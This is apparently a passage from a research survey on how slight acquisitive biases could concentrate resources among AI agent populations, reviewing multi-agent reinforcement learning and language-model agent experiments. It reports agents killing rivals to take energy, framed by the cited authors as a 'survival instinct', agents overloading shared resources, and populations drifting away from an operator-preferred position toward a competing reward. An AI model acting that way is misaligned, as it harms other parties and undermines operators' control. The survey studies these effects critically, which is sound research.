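The learning rules for mean-field games give every agent the same policy. When researchers train agents separately, some can get ahead by learning faster, and agents with identical goals can end up with very unequal rewards. This inequality usually comes from the environment or the rule for dividing the resource. Very few of these simulations vary the agents' goals, and none varies a small reward for holding resources, so they are only indirect evidence about slight biases toward holding them.

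### Apples that grow back

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained 12 agents to collect apples on a grid. Each agent has its own neural network and learns only from the apples it collects. At each step, a missing apple has a 10% chance of growing back if more than four apples remain nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps of the 1,000-step game. The measure of equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total rewards.

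For roughly the first 900 games, the agents get better at finding apples. Then they become so good that they strip the map, and at the worst point they collect fewer than half as many apples per game as they did when moving at random. The harvest starts to recover after about 1,500 games, because the agents have learned to shoot one another and fewer of them are picking apples at any one time, though their goals have not changed. As at the fishing ground, weak optimizers do better as a group than more competent ones, at least until the competent ones start shooting one another.

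To study inequality, Perolat and colleagues divided the map into walled regions. Rewards were much more unequal when each region had a single entrance, which an agent could guard with its beam, than when the regions had extra entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but they never did if apples grew back faster in one region.

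Each game starts with a new set of apples, so wealth doesn't compound. An agent carries over only its skill, including its ability to hold territory. Since all 12 agents had the same goals and abilities, luck in learning was enough to produce the lead. An agent with a slight acquisitive bias might learn to guard a region a little sooner, and on the map with one rich region, that could decide who controls it permanently. This is a guess, because Perolat and colleagues changed the walls but not the reward.

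In other experiments, they did give some agents an advantage. When only one of the 12 could use the beam, it defended a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who exhausted the rest of the map. When all 12 could use it, each agent eventually did better by firing, whatever the others did, although the average reward would have been highest with seven of them not firing. In an appendix, they also mixed patient agents with impatient ones and compared the two groups' average rewards. That is the right kind of comparison for a biased minority, but the difference between the groups wasn't slight, since their discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 correspond to planning horizons of 100 and 10 steps.

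### Very large populations

*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the largest simulations, in which predators starve unless they catch prey. Predators are rewarded for catching prey and can hunt alone or in groups. If several groups surround the same animal, the largest group gets it and divides it equally among its members.

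In the main experiment, which started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey, the two populations rose and fell in regular cycles, much as in the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard ecological model of predators and prey. The predators died out when learning was switched off. A second experiment had two million predators that never starved. Almost all of them stopped hunting in groups when the experimenters added prey that one predator could catch alone, and many resumed when catching the prey required a group.

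Yang, Yu and their colleagues didn't measure inequality. Doing so would have been useful because their rule gives the whole catch to the largest group, an extreme version of the richer trader's advantage in the exchange models. Within a group, however, predators share the catch equally. All predators also use the same network, with only a short identity code to tell them apart, so no predator can turn early luck into greater skill as the first guard in the orchard did.

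Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, built a world modelled on online role-playing games, with up to 128 agents at once. Agents look for food and water and can attack each other. They receive a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive, so food matters only because it keeps them alive. Agents trained in large populations outlived agents trained in small ones when both were put into the same world. When the population consisted of up to eight groups with separate networks, the groups spread out to different parts of the map to avoid competing. This is a form of crowding response, and a slight bias has little effect on the average when agents can go elsewhere. Suarez and colleagues reported the agents' lifetimes and movements but did not report which agents held the food.

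*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a later version that can hold more than 1,000 agents and adds trade, gold and equipment. Agents can therefore accumulate wealth, which they mostly could not do in the original version. The competition used it to rank teams of agents.

### Trade and taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, measured inequality directly, but in a population of four or ten. The agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. An agent with $C$ coins that has done an amount of labour $L$ has utility

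$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L ,$$

and its reward in each step is the change in $u$. A second learner, the planner, sets the income tax and divides the revenue equally.

Agents differed in how many coins they earned per house. The unskilled ones learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent bought materials, worked the hardest and became the richest. The economy was most productive and least equal without taxes. In the first version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. In the 2021 version with four agents, the learned taxes made the product of equality and productivity 12% higher than a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare,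 and on agents being able to respond only through the actions in the simulation.

Most of this inequality comes from skill, which Zheng and colleagues drew from a heavily skewed distribution. Their simulations can show how much a tax offsets it. Their utility function also contains a usable measure of acquisitiveness, $\eta$. The larger $\eta$ is, the faster the utility of additional coins falls, so lowering it slightly for some agents would give them a slight acquisitive bias. The published comparisons are between tax systems and maps, not values of $\eta$.

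A recent successor, *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), follows households in several groups for up to 300 simulated years and reports the Gini coefficients of income and wealth within each group. It compares training methods but again does not vary greed. A run can end early if inequality exceeds a preset limit, which is sensible for training but would cut off the runs in which wealth was about to condense. A Gini coefficient calculated within groups also can't detect one group growing richer relative to another.

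### Common pools on networks

Several newer studies train only the institution that divides the resource. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had groups of four people play a game in which each player receives money from a common pool and decides how much to put back, and the money put back grows. When players received money in proportion to their last contribution, the Gini coefficient of their earnings was just under 0.4, and no game reached the 40th round with all four still taking part. A planner trained on simulated players lowered the coefficient to just over 0.2 and raised total earnings by about 150%. The planner was rewarded for total earnings, not for equality.

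Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, moved this problem to networks of 50 individuals with an average of four neighbours each. Everyone starts with 20 units, and a randomly chosen half contributes to the pools around them. Individuals then follow a softmax rule under which they tend to copy neighbours who earn more. They are therefore weak optimizers that imitate instead of learning by reinforcement. Anyone whose holdings fall too low can no longer contribute.

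With equal sharing, contributions collapsed and nearly everybody ended up with nothing. In one type of network, the Gini coefficient was close to 1 because a few individuals held the little that was left. With sharing in proportion to contributions, about half of the population kept contributing, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. On networks with a few well-connected hubs, a trained planner got nearly everybody to contribute, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

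If half of a population holds nothing, the coefficient is 0.5 even when the other half shares everything equally. For the overall coefficient to reach 0.65, the coefficient among contributors must be about 0.3, roughly the level under the planner. This suggests that the planner helps mainly by keeping people out of the poverty trap and does less to reduce inequality among contributors.

All 50 individuals follow the same rule, so early chance and network position determine who gets caught in the trap. An individual slightly reluctant to give resources away would probably be worse off under proportional sharing, since those who don't contribute receive nothing. Under equal sharing, the same reluctance would benefit the individual and speed up the collapse. The sharing rule alone can therefore determine whether an acquisitive bias makes an agent rich.

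Inequality can rise when agents are less selfish. In *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions* (2025), agents with fixed strategies trade on a network with money from a bank. The Gini coefficient tended to keep rising when either cooperators or agents that copy their partner's last move replaced agents that always defect. It was highest when the bank had unlimited reserves. These agents don't learn, so they can't respond to the inequality they create.

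### Experiments that vary selfishness

The closest existing work to a test of acquisitive bias varies how much agents care about others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents, of which five at a time played one of two games. The first was an orchard like the one above. In the second, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Agent $i$ maximizes

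$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\,\theta_i - \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)\right| ,$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ the average reward of the others. The angle $\theta_i$ describes the division it prefers: 0° means everything for itself, 45° an equal split and 90° everything for the others. The weight $w$ was 0.2 in the orchard and 0.1 in Cleanup. In identical populations all agents have the same angle, and in mixed ones the angles vary around an average.

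| Population | Total reward, orchard | Total reward, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Identical, 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Identical, 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 2 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Near the selfish end, moderate changes in the angle make hardly any difference. Ordinary selfish agents already use up the orchard and neglect the river, so making them slightly greedier could well have no visible effect on the total.

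McKee and colleagues were surprised to find that populations of identical altruists earned a high total reward but had more inequality than most other populations. A small proportion of the agents received most of the reward. They explain that in identical populations that share rewards, some agents tend to stop collecting for themselves and do the work that benefits everyone. Rewards were concentrated even though all the agents had the same goals, including a preference for others to get the rewards. A high concentration of resources in a trained population is therefore poor evidence that its members are acquisitive.

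Which preferences work best also depends on the environment. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) found that the best average angle for a mixed population of five agents was 15° in an orchard game and 75° in Cleanup.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) varied selfishness in smaller steps. Each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Completely selfish groups ($s=1$) of two to four agents kept an orchard productive in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven exhausted it. The same selfishness does more damage in a larger group because each agent bears less of the future loss from each apple it takes.

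They then lowered $s$ step by step. In one of the games with seven agents, the group's total reward changed as follows.

| Fraction kept, $s$ | Weight on own reward relative to each other agent's | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 524 |

Raising the relative weight from 2.5 to 3 reduces the group's reward by 45%, whereas changes below 2.5 have no clear effect. A fairly small increase in selfishness can therefore be very harmful near a tipping point but harmless elsewhere. Willis and colleagues deliberately started with agents that had already learned to be selfish, and a group that had first learned to cooperate might tolerate more selfishness before reaching the tipping point. They also gave every agent the same $s$ and measured only the total reward, so the experiment shows how much reward the group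 loses but not how reward is divided among agents.

Differences between agents can raise total utility. In the simulated financial market of *Emergence from Emergence* (2025), agents differ in patience and risk aversion. Giving every agent the average patience and risk aversion substantially lowered total utility, because patient and impatient traders can each offer what the other wants. This is consistent with Becker's result that the most patient household ends up with all the capital, since trade can benefit both sides while one slowly becomes much richer. Reporting only total utility would not reveal this growing gap in wealth.

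### Power between two agents with unrelated goals

Another approach measures what agents could achieve instead of what they hold. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) extend the single-agent definition of power to two agents in a maze with 31 squares. They draw a random goal for each agent. The first agent, which stands for a human, learns its best policy while the second moves at random. They then freeze this policy and train the second agent, which stands for a powerful AI, to do as well as possible against it. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and define each agent's power at a given combination of positions as its average future reward from there.

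Although the two agents' goals are unrelated, their power was negatively correlated in every version. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking has opposite effects depending on how far-sighted the agents are, because short-sighted agents both prefer not to stand next to each other, whereas a far-sighted second agent can trap the first in a dead end. Harris and Suo noticed that trapping became valuable rather abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9. If this holds up, a slight increase in patience could matter a great deal near that threshold and hardly at all elsewhere. On a simpler nine-square grid, the conflict over positions disappeared only when the correlation between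 the agents' goals reached about 0.2.

Part of this conflict is built into the goals. Each random goal assigns a reward to every combination of the two agents' positions, so whenever one agent moves, the other's rewards change. If each agent cared only about its own square and they couldn't block each other, neither's power would depend on the other's position, and the correlation would be zero. The result therefore applies to agents whose goals concern a shared world, which is realistic only in some cases. In addition, one agent always adapts to the other, neither can accumulate anything, and neither has an added preference for power.

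*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces grid worlds with a third agent, a bystander that pursues its own goals while an assistant learns to help a user. The assistant's reward does not include the bystander's ability to influence its own future. The experimenters measure that ability only afterwards and compare it with the bystander's ability when the assistant moves at random. This is a small-scale way to study how one group can lose influence to another without anyone intending it, but it leaves open what happens in large populations.

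### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives agents a small reward for their holdings and then varies its size. An experiment could do this in an orchard where agents store apples, by varying $\beta$ in the reward $r+\beta h$. Here $r$ is 1 for each apple an agent eats, and $h$ is the number it has stored.

An agent receives this reward again in every step, so even a small $\beta$ can have a large effect. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an apple that stays in store forever is worth $\beta/(1-\gamma) = 100\beta$, so $\beta = 0.01$ makes hoarding an apple worth as much as eating it. The experiment should therefore specify the bias as $\beta/(1-\gamma)$.

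| What to vary | Values |
|---|---|
| Worth of storing an apple forever, compared with eating it | 0, 0.1%, 1%, 10% |
| Number of agents | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 |
| Agents with the bias | all of them, a tenth of them, one |
| Use of stored apples | none, or they help an agent to collect more |

The number of apples should grow with the population in one set of runs and stay fixed in another, since Papazyan's contest gave opposite results in these two cases. For each run, researchers should record the Gini coefficient, the richest agent's share, the effective number of agents, and the biased group's share relative to its size. To measure waste, they should also compare the number of apples eaten with the number eaten by a population trained to maximize the total.

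The solved models make different predictions about a biased group that makes up a tenth of the population. In a contest with nearly linear costs, the group should gain more as the population grows. If stored apples help agents collect more, the group should gain more the longer the run lasts, and a bias one-tenth as large should take about ten times as long to have the same effect. If agents avoid crowds and gains don't compound, the group's gain should stay small. If every agent has the bias, nobody should gain on average, and the main change should be in the number of apples eaten.

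Slight effects are hard to detect in small populations. Suppose that luck alone gives individual holdings a standard deviation of half the average, and that the bias makes the agents that have it 1% richer. With 12 agents, six of them biased, it would take about 3,300 independent runs for this difference to reach twice its standard error. With a tenth of the agents biased, it would take about 110 runs for a population of 1,000 and about 11 for a population of 10,000. Willis and colleagues trained each setting five times, and Zheng and colleagues used ten runs for their main comparison.

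These figures assume that the agents' luck is independent. If all biased agents share one network, as the predators did, adding more copies doesn't average out what that network happened to learn. A simulation of a large population would need many separately trained networks for each type of agent, or many more repetitions of the full training run.

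## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent without further training. The experimenter describes a game in a prompt, the model answers with a move, and copies of the model make up the population. These experiments are cheap to run, but the agents keep tendencies from their training, and a single sentence in the prompt can change what they do. The experiments below test whether small advantages compound when language models place the bets, and whether a mean-field equation can describe how such a population responds to incentives. None of them varies a small reward for holding resources.

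### A betting market with unequal information

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran a market among three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and published the predictions and decision rules beforehand. In each of 40 rounds, three coin tosses produced one of eight outcomes. All three agents observed the same toss, but their sensors were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. Each agent spread its wealth over the eight outcomes, and those that had bet on the correct outcome shared the whole pool in proportion to their bets on it.

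The agent with the perfect sensor ended up with at least 99.9% of the pool in all five runs. Market selection theory predicts both this outcome and its speed. If agents bet in proportion to the probabilities they believe, the logarithm of the ratio between two agents' wealth grows each round, on average, by the difference in their information. This difference is 0.325 between the perfect sensor and the 10% sensor, so the wealth ratio should grow by a factor of about 440,000 over 40 rounds.

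Qian checked this relation separately by asking agents to state probabilities under four sensor arrangements. The largest discrepancy was 0.046, just within the limit of 0.05 set in advance. The relation must hold exactly when the stated probabilities are exactly right, so the check mainly shows that the model calculates such probabilities almost correctly.

Sensors that are wrong 10% or 25% of the time are substantial handicaps. The handicap would be slight if two agents started with equal wealth and one had a perfect sensor while the other's was wrong 1% of the time. In two out of three markets of 40 rounds, the second sensor makes no mistakes, and the better-informed agent finishes with only about 60% of the pool. If the second sensor makes a single mistake, the better-informed agent finishes with more than 99%. A slight advantage in information can therefore go unnoticed for many rounds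 and then give one agent nearly the whole pool in a single round.

In a second market, two agents received identical signals and should have finished with equal wealth. They did in two of the five runs, but in two others they finished with 75% and 25% of the wealth, and with 37.5% and 62.5%. Qian could not score the fifth run because in one round nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred. The proposed explanation is that copies of a model sometimes answer differently by chance, and that an agent that stakes everything can't recover from one bad bet. But the poorer agent still held at least a quarter of the wealth in both unequal runs, so it had not gone bankrupt. Its loss was permanent only in the sense that once the two agents bet alike again, their wealth grows by the same factor and their shares stay the same.

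### A population that jumps

Qian's other experiment tests a mean-field prediction directly. Twenty agents repeatedly choose a position from 0 to 15, knowing the payoffs and their neighbours' positions. Position 0 represents what the operator wants, and it pays a bonus $\gamma$. A competing reward rises by $g$ with each step away from 0, reaches its peak of $12g$ at position 12 and then falls. Agents also earn a small extra payoff for standing where their neighbours stand. The theory predicts that the population's average distance from position 0 is proportional to

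$$\frac{V g}{\gamma},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the agents' positions. Doubling the temptation doubles the distance and doubling the bonus halves it, provided that the agents stay spread out.

The agents did not stay spread out. Qian required a variance of at least 5.31, a quarter of what random scatter would give, before applying the formula. In 72 runs, eight for each combination of $g$ and $\gamma$, the highest variance was 4.85 and the median was zero. The average distance from position 0 was as follows.

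| Bonus at position 0 | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

The population goes wherever the payoff is higher, so the boundary lies where the bonus equals the peak reward. In the middle cell, with $\gamma = 6$ and $g = 0.7$, an agent earns 6 at position 0 and $12 \times 0.7 = 8.4$ at position 12. In seven of the eight runs the population gathered at or near position 12, and in the other nearly all agents stood at 0. When Qian raised the bonus to 6.5, still below 8.4, all eight populations ended up near the peak. Lowering $g$ to 0.2 instead cut the peak reward to 2.4, and all eight moved to exactly position 0. If the variance had stayed the same, the formula would have predicted an 8% shorter distance in the first case and a distance of about 3 in the second. Qian treats this last comparison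 as exploratory.

In each of the three cells just on the reward's side of the boundary, one run ended near position 0. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, so the starting arrangement probably mattered as well as luck during the game. The 72 runs therefore provide less evidence than 72 independent runs would.

Qian's conclusion that the mean-field regime does not exist in any tested population of language models is too broad, because the softmax population equation also has two stable states and sudden jumps once agents influence one another strongly enough. Perfect optimizers in a mean-field game would switch at about the same boundary. The results are evidence against a narrower assumption, that a small increase in oversight always produces a small increase in compliance. In an earlier trial with a much smaller model, of 1.5 billion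 parameters, the agents stayed scattered almost at random whatever the payoffs, whereas the stronger optimizers all moved together. A population between these extremes might still respond smoothly.

Qian worked alone on a budget of $139, with one model, no more than 20 agents and at most 18 rounds in the grid. Agents accumulate nothing in the grid, so its results concern where a population goes, not which agents become wealthy.

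### How small individual leanings add up

Three larger studies measured how strongly agents copy one another when settling on words, opinions or songs. Unlike a resource, the same opinion can belong to everyone at once, so complete agreement in these studies is not evidence about inequality between agents. The studies can measure the herding that turns a slight individual leaning into a strong collective one.

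#### Agreeing on a word

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) drew pairs of agents at random and had each agent choose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five encounters, so it had 1,365 possible memories. They extracted each model's word probabilities for every possible memory, which let them simulate populations of two to about 10,000 agents without calling the model again. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words.

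Interaction often amplified an initial leaning, but it could also create or reverse one. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups got larger. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

The softmax equation with a fixed bias can't produce such a reversal from an even start. Here the agents' leaning changes once they have a history, so a test of one agent with an empty memory may get even the direction of the leaning wrong. This is a concern for acquisitive leanings because safety tests usually examine one agent at a time.

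A more detailed mean-field equation, which tracks the fraction of agents with each possible memory, did predict the outcomes. Above a critical population size, every run that reached agreement chose the word the equation predicted. The critical size ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. The equation also accounted for the few cases in which large Llama populations never agreed.

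#### Getting stuck with the wrong opinion

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly other agents' opinions influence an agent. They showed one agent the opinions of the 49 others, asked which of two opinions it supported, updated the list, and repeated this with another agent chosen at random. The agents had no memory and received no reward. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the answers closely followed a softmax curve in almost every case. The population should therefore settle where $m = \tanh(b + Jm)$. Here $m$ is the average opinion, $b$ is the agents' bias toward one opinion, and $J$ is the strength of the others' influence. Both $b$ and $J$ can be estimated from the curve.

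If $J$ is above 1, a population can remain stuck with the opinion its members like less, as long as their bias is below

$$b_c = \sqrt{J(J-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{J}} .$$

For $J = 1.2$ this gives 0.056, the bias at which the lower state disappeared in the earlier example. For $J = 3$ it gives 1.30, which is no longer a slight bias. An agent with that bias picks its preferred opinion 93% of the time when the others are evenly divided, but most of a population with slightly less bias can continue to hold the opposite opinion.

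De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary directly by starting populations with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs of opinions for each model. The formula did well at separating the populations that stayed there from those that recovered. The region where a population can get stuck contained over 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

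De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On one question, 35 stubborn agents permanently tipped a population of 50, but on another, even 225 had no lasting effect. They report that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases, but the example they illustrate took a far larger share.

The questions in this study were mostly about politics and policy, but the procedure for measuring the pull could also measure a bias toward acquiring more if the two options were taking another unit of something and leaving it.

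#### Making songs popular

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment with human listeners. Each agent chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents decided independently, and another sixteen groups of 720 could see how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight of these groups also saw the titles ranked by popularity. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

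When agents saw the ranking, recommendations became more unequally divided between songs for all 13 models. The choices of the first 30 agents then predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. People behaved differently in the original experiment. In 15 of 16 groups, popularity moved back towards what independent listeners liked, whereas with language models and ranked titles there was on average almost no correction. (The comparison is rough, because people heard the songs and the models only read them.)

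Hashemi and colleagues did not fit a mean-field equation. Their experiment comes closest to resource concentration because recommendations accumulate over time, although they accumulate for songs rather than agents. If each song belonged to an agent that earned money from recommendations, the audience's bias alone could give a few owners most of the income, even if they were no greedier than the rest.

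More capable models herded less in this experiment, while De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. Both findings may be right, because the experiments differed. Here, agents could judge the songs themselves, and the models that most resisted herding were mostly ones that reason before answering. De Marzo and colleagues gave agents only a list of opinions and turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The pull $J$ seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

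An agent's response also depends on how many others it sees. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that mean-field theory reproduces how sharing spreads through a network if the response is fitted separately for each number of contacts. A response curve from one large group failed even on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts, between 6 and 12. A $J$ obtained by showing an agent all 49 others may therefore be wrong for agents that deal with only a few. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) cautions more generally that an average often describes a population adequately but misses the tails, where concentration would show up.

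### Competing for a scarce resource

Few experiments report how holdings are divided among language-model agents, and a published Gini coefficient may measure something else. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), the coefficient rises from 0.20 among 8 agents to 0.39 among 512, but it measures inequality in reasoning effort, which agents use rather than possess. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) is closer to the question. It describes a live arena where agents accumulate points and four agents hold about half of the total. The laboratory experiments mostly record what agents try to take.

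#### Too many requests

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide each round whether to request a unit from a system with capacity for only one or two. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and total demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31%.

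A coin flip is a demanding standard, because an agent that wants points should not follow it. If the others request half of the time, requesting wins far more often than holding back. The payoffs imply an equilibrium in which all four agents request with the same probability, 65%, and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to ordinary selfish play, and only the larger ones took noticeably more. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed in more than model size, so size may not be the cause.

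They suspect that similar reasoning leads the agents to act at the same moment. Their data give this limited support, since the correlations between agents' choices were low in the groups for which they report them. High average demand is enough to explain the overload. If three agents each independently make requests 80% of the time, and the system has room for only one, it is overloaded in about 90% of rounds.

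The personality in the prompt made a much bigger difference than the size of the model. When three agents shared a system with room for one, those that Mori and Johnson told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, while those told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89%.

Agents that made frequent requests did not do better, either. Almost half of the 154 agents across all runs fell into a group that requested a unit in about 85% of rounds and rarely got one. The most successful group requested one in about 59%. These agents were mostly not playing against each other, so the comparison doesn't show what a minority of frequent requesters would gain. Johnson's follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), reports that more sophisticated agents can help or harm the population, depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

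#### Fighting over energy

The agents in the Mori and Johnson experiment were told to maximize their payoff. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave theirs no goal, not even survival. These agents moved around a grid, used up energy and died when it ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it had. The prompt listed killing among the available actions.

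In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They call the attacks evidence of a genuine survival instinct. That interpretation seems too strong, given that one sentence prevented most of GPT-4o's attacks, but there are too few trials to settle it. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. With that many, a change of this size would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

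Attacking to avoid starvation also differs from an acquisitive bias. *Human Values Matter* (2026) makes this distinction by counting as power-seeking only the pursuit of control, influence or a surplus beyond short-term survival.

Behaviour when resources are plentiful is therefore more informative. Alone on a grid with food, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. It had little else to do, so this is weak evidence of acquisitiveness. In a larger world with two rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. This is satisficing, or stopping when one has enough, and no one had instructed them to do it. GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami did not report how unequal the agents' energy became.

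#### Learning to bid less

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a network allocation game equivalent to the lottery contest, with bids in place of effort. In one example, two Gemini Pro agents each valued the whole resource at 2. Agents prompted to maximize only their current-round payoff converged to the equilibrium, which in this example is a bid of 0.5 each.

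Under another prompt, which covered ten rounds, the agents bid much less. They were bidding 0.1 and 0.2 by the second round and eventually settled near the best joint outcome. This prompt told them that lowering both bids would leave the shares unchanged and save money. It also recommended signalling an intention to cooperate and punishing a rival that took advantage. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can carry out such a plan, but it doesn't show that they would think of it themselves.

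Yao and colleagues also studied a Cournot game, in which producers choose quantities and each extra unit lowers the price for all of them. Two identical agents cut production from 5 units each to 3.75 within five rounds, which raised each one's payoff from 25 to 28. When the experimenters made the rival overproduce, the agent retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the rival cut back. It became more selfish again in the last two rounds, when little future cooperation was left to protect.

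The more important finding for large populations is that agents that could see only the total of all actions behaved erratically and did not learn to cooperate, even though their payoffs depended only on their own action and that total. An agent in a very large population usually has no more information than this. The good behaviour of two agents that can watch each other is therefore weak evidence of how a thousand agents would behave with only the total to go on.

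Cooperating agents also chose similar quantities when one valued the good slightly more than the other, and they switched abruptly to selfish play only when the difference was large. By contrast, in the solved lottery contest with 1,000 agents, a 0.1% difference in valuation tripled an agent's share. Agents that habitually match their rivals can apparently prevent this amplification, at least when there are only two of them.

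In larger shared pools, restraint is less common. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave one agent more power than the others and found that, averaged across six models, outcomes worsened by 29% to 87%, depending on the measure. By contrast, the owner of 30% of the agents in the fishing example reduced waste, but that owner was a perfect optimizer.

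### Model, prompt and scarcity

The experiments on resource competition differ in all three respects at once, which makes comparisons between them treacherous.

| Experiment | Prompt | Scarcity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson, 3 or 4 agents | maximize payoff, often with a personality | room for a third to two thirds of the agents | too many requests, except from cautious agents |
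| Masumori and Ikegami, 2 agents | no goal, killing listed as an option | no food | three of eight models attack, two share |
| Masumori and Ikegami, up to 60 agents | no goal, killing listed as an option | rich patches of food | GPT-4.1-mini stops at enough, GPT-4o keeps exploring |
| Yao and colleagues, one-round prompt | maximize payoff in this round | fixed prize | selfish equilibrium |
| Yao and colleagues, ten-round prompt | explains the benefit of low bids | the same fixed prize | cooperation |

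Only the survival experiment could show whether agents acquire resources without being told to earn or win anything, and its clearest results concern starvation. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments. With the same prompt and the same lack of food, attack rates ranged from 0 to 83% depending on the model. More recent models from the same company did not behave like GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 never attacked. Some GPT-4o agents also attacked others in the larger world, where there was food, so scarcity was not necessary for violence.

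Sensitivity to prompt wording makes it very hard to study slight biases this way. A sentence about optimism or caution shifted the overload rate by 64 percentage points, and a sentence about a game apparently replaced most of GPT-4o's attacks with more peaceful actions. Effects this large would hide a 1% bias towards taking more in any single prompt. An experiment would have to compare biased and unbiased agents across many wordings, and in groups much larger than three or four.

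## Records of real populations: miners, farms, wealth and deployed agents

Real populations can be far larger than the groups of language models in these experiments, and some have left records covering many years. But researchers did not set the strength of acquisitive bias in these populations and can rarely infer it from the records, so the records are weak evidence about the effects of a slight bias. They are more useful for checking whether resources concentrate as much as the theoretical models predict, and by the same mechanism.

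### Bitcoin addresses, miners and pools

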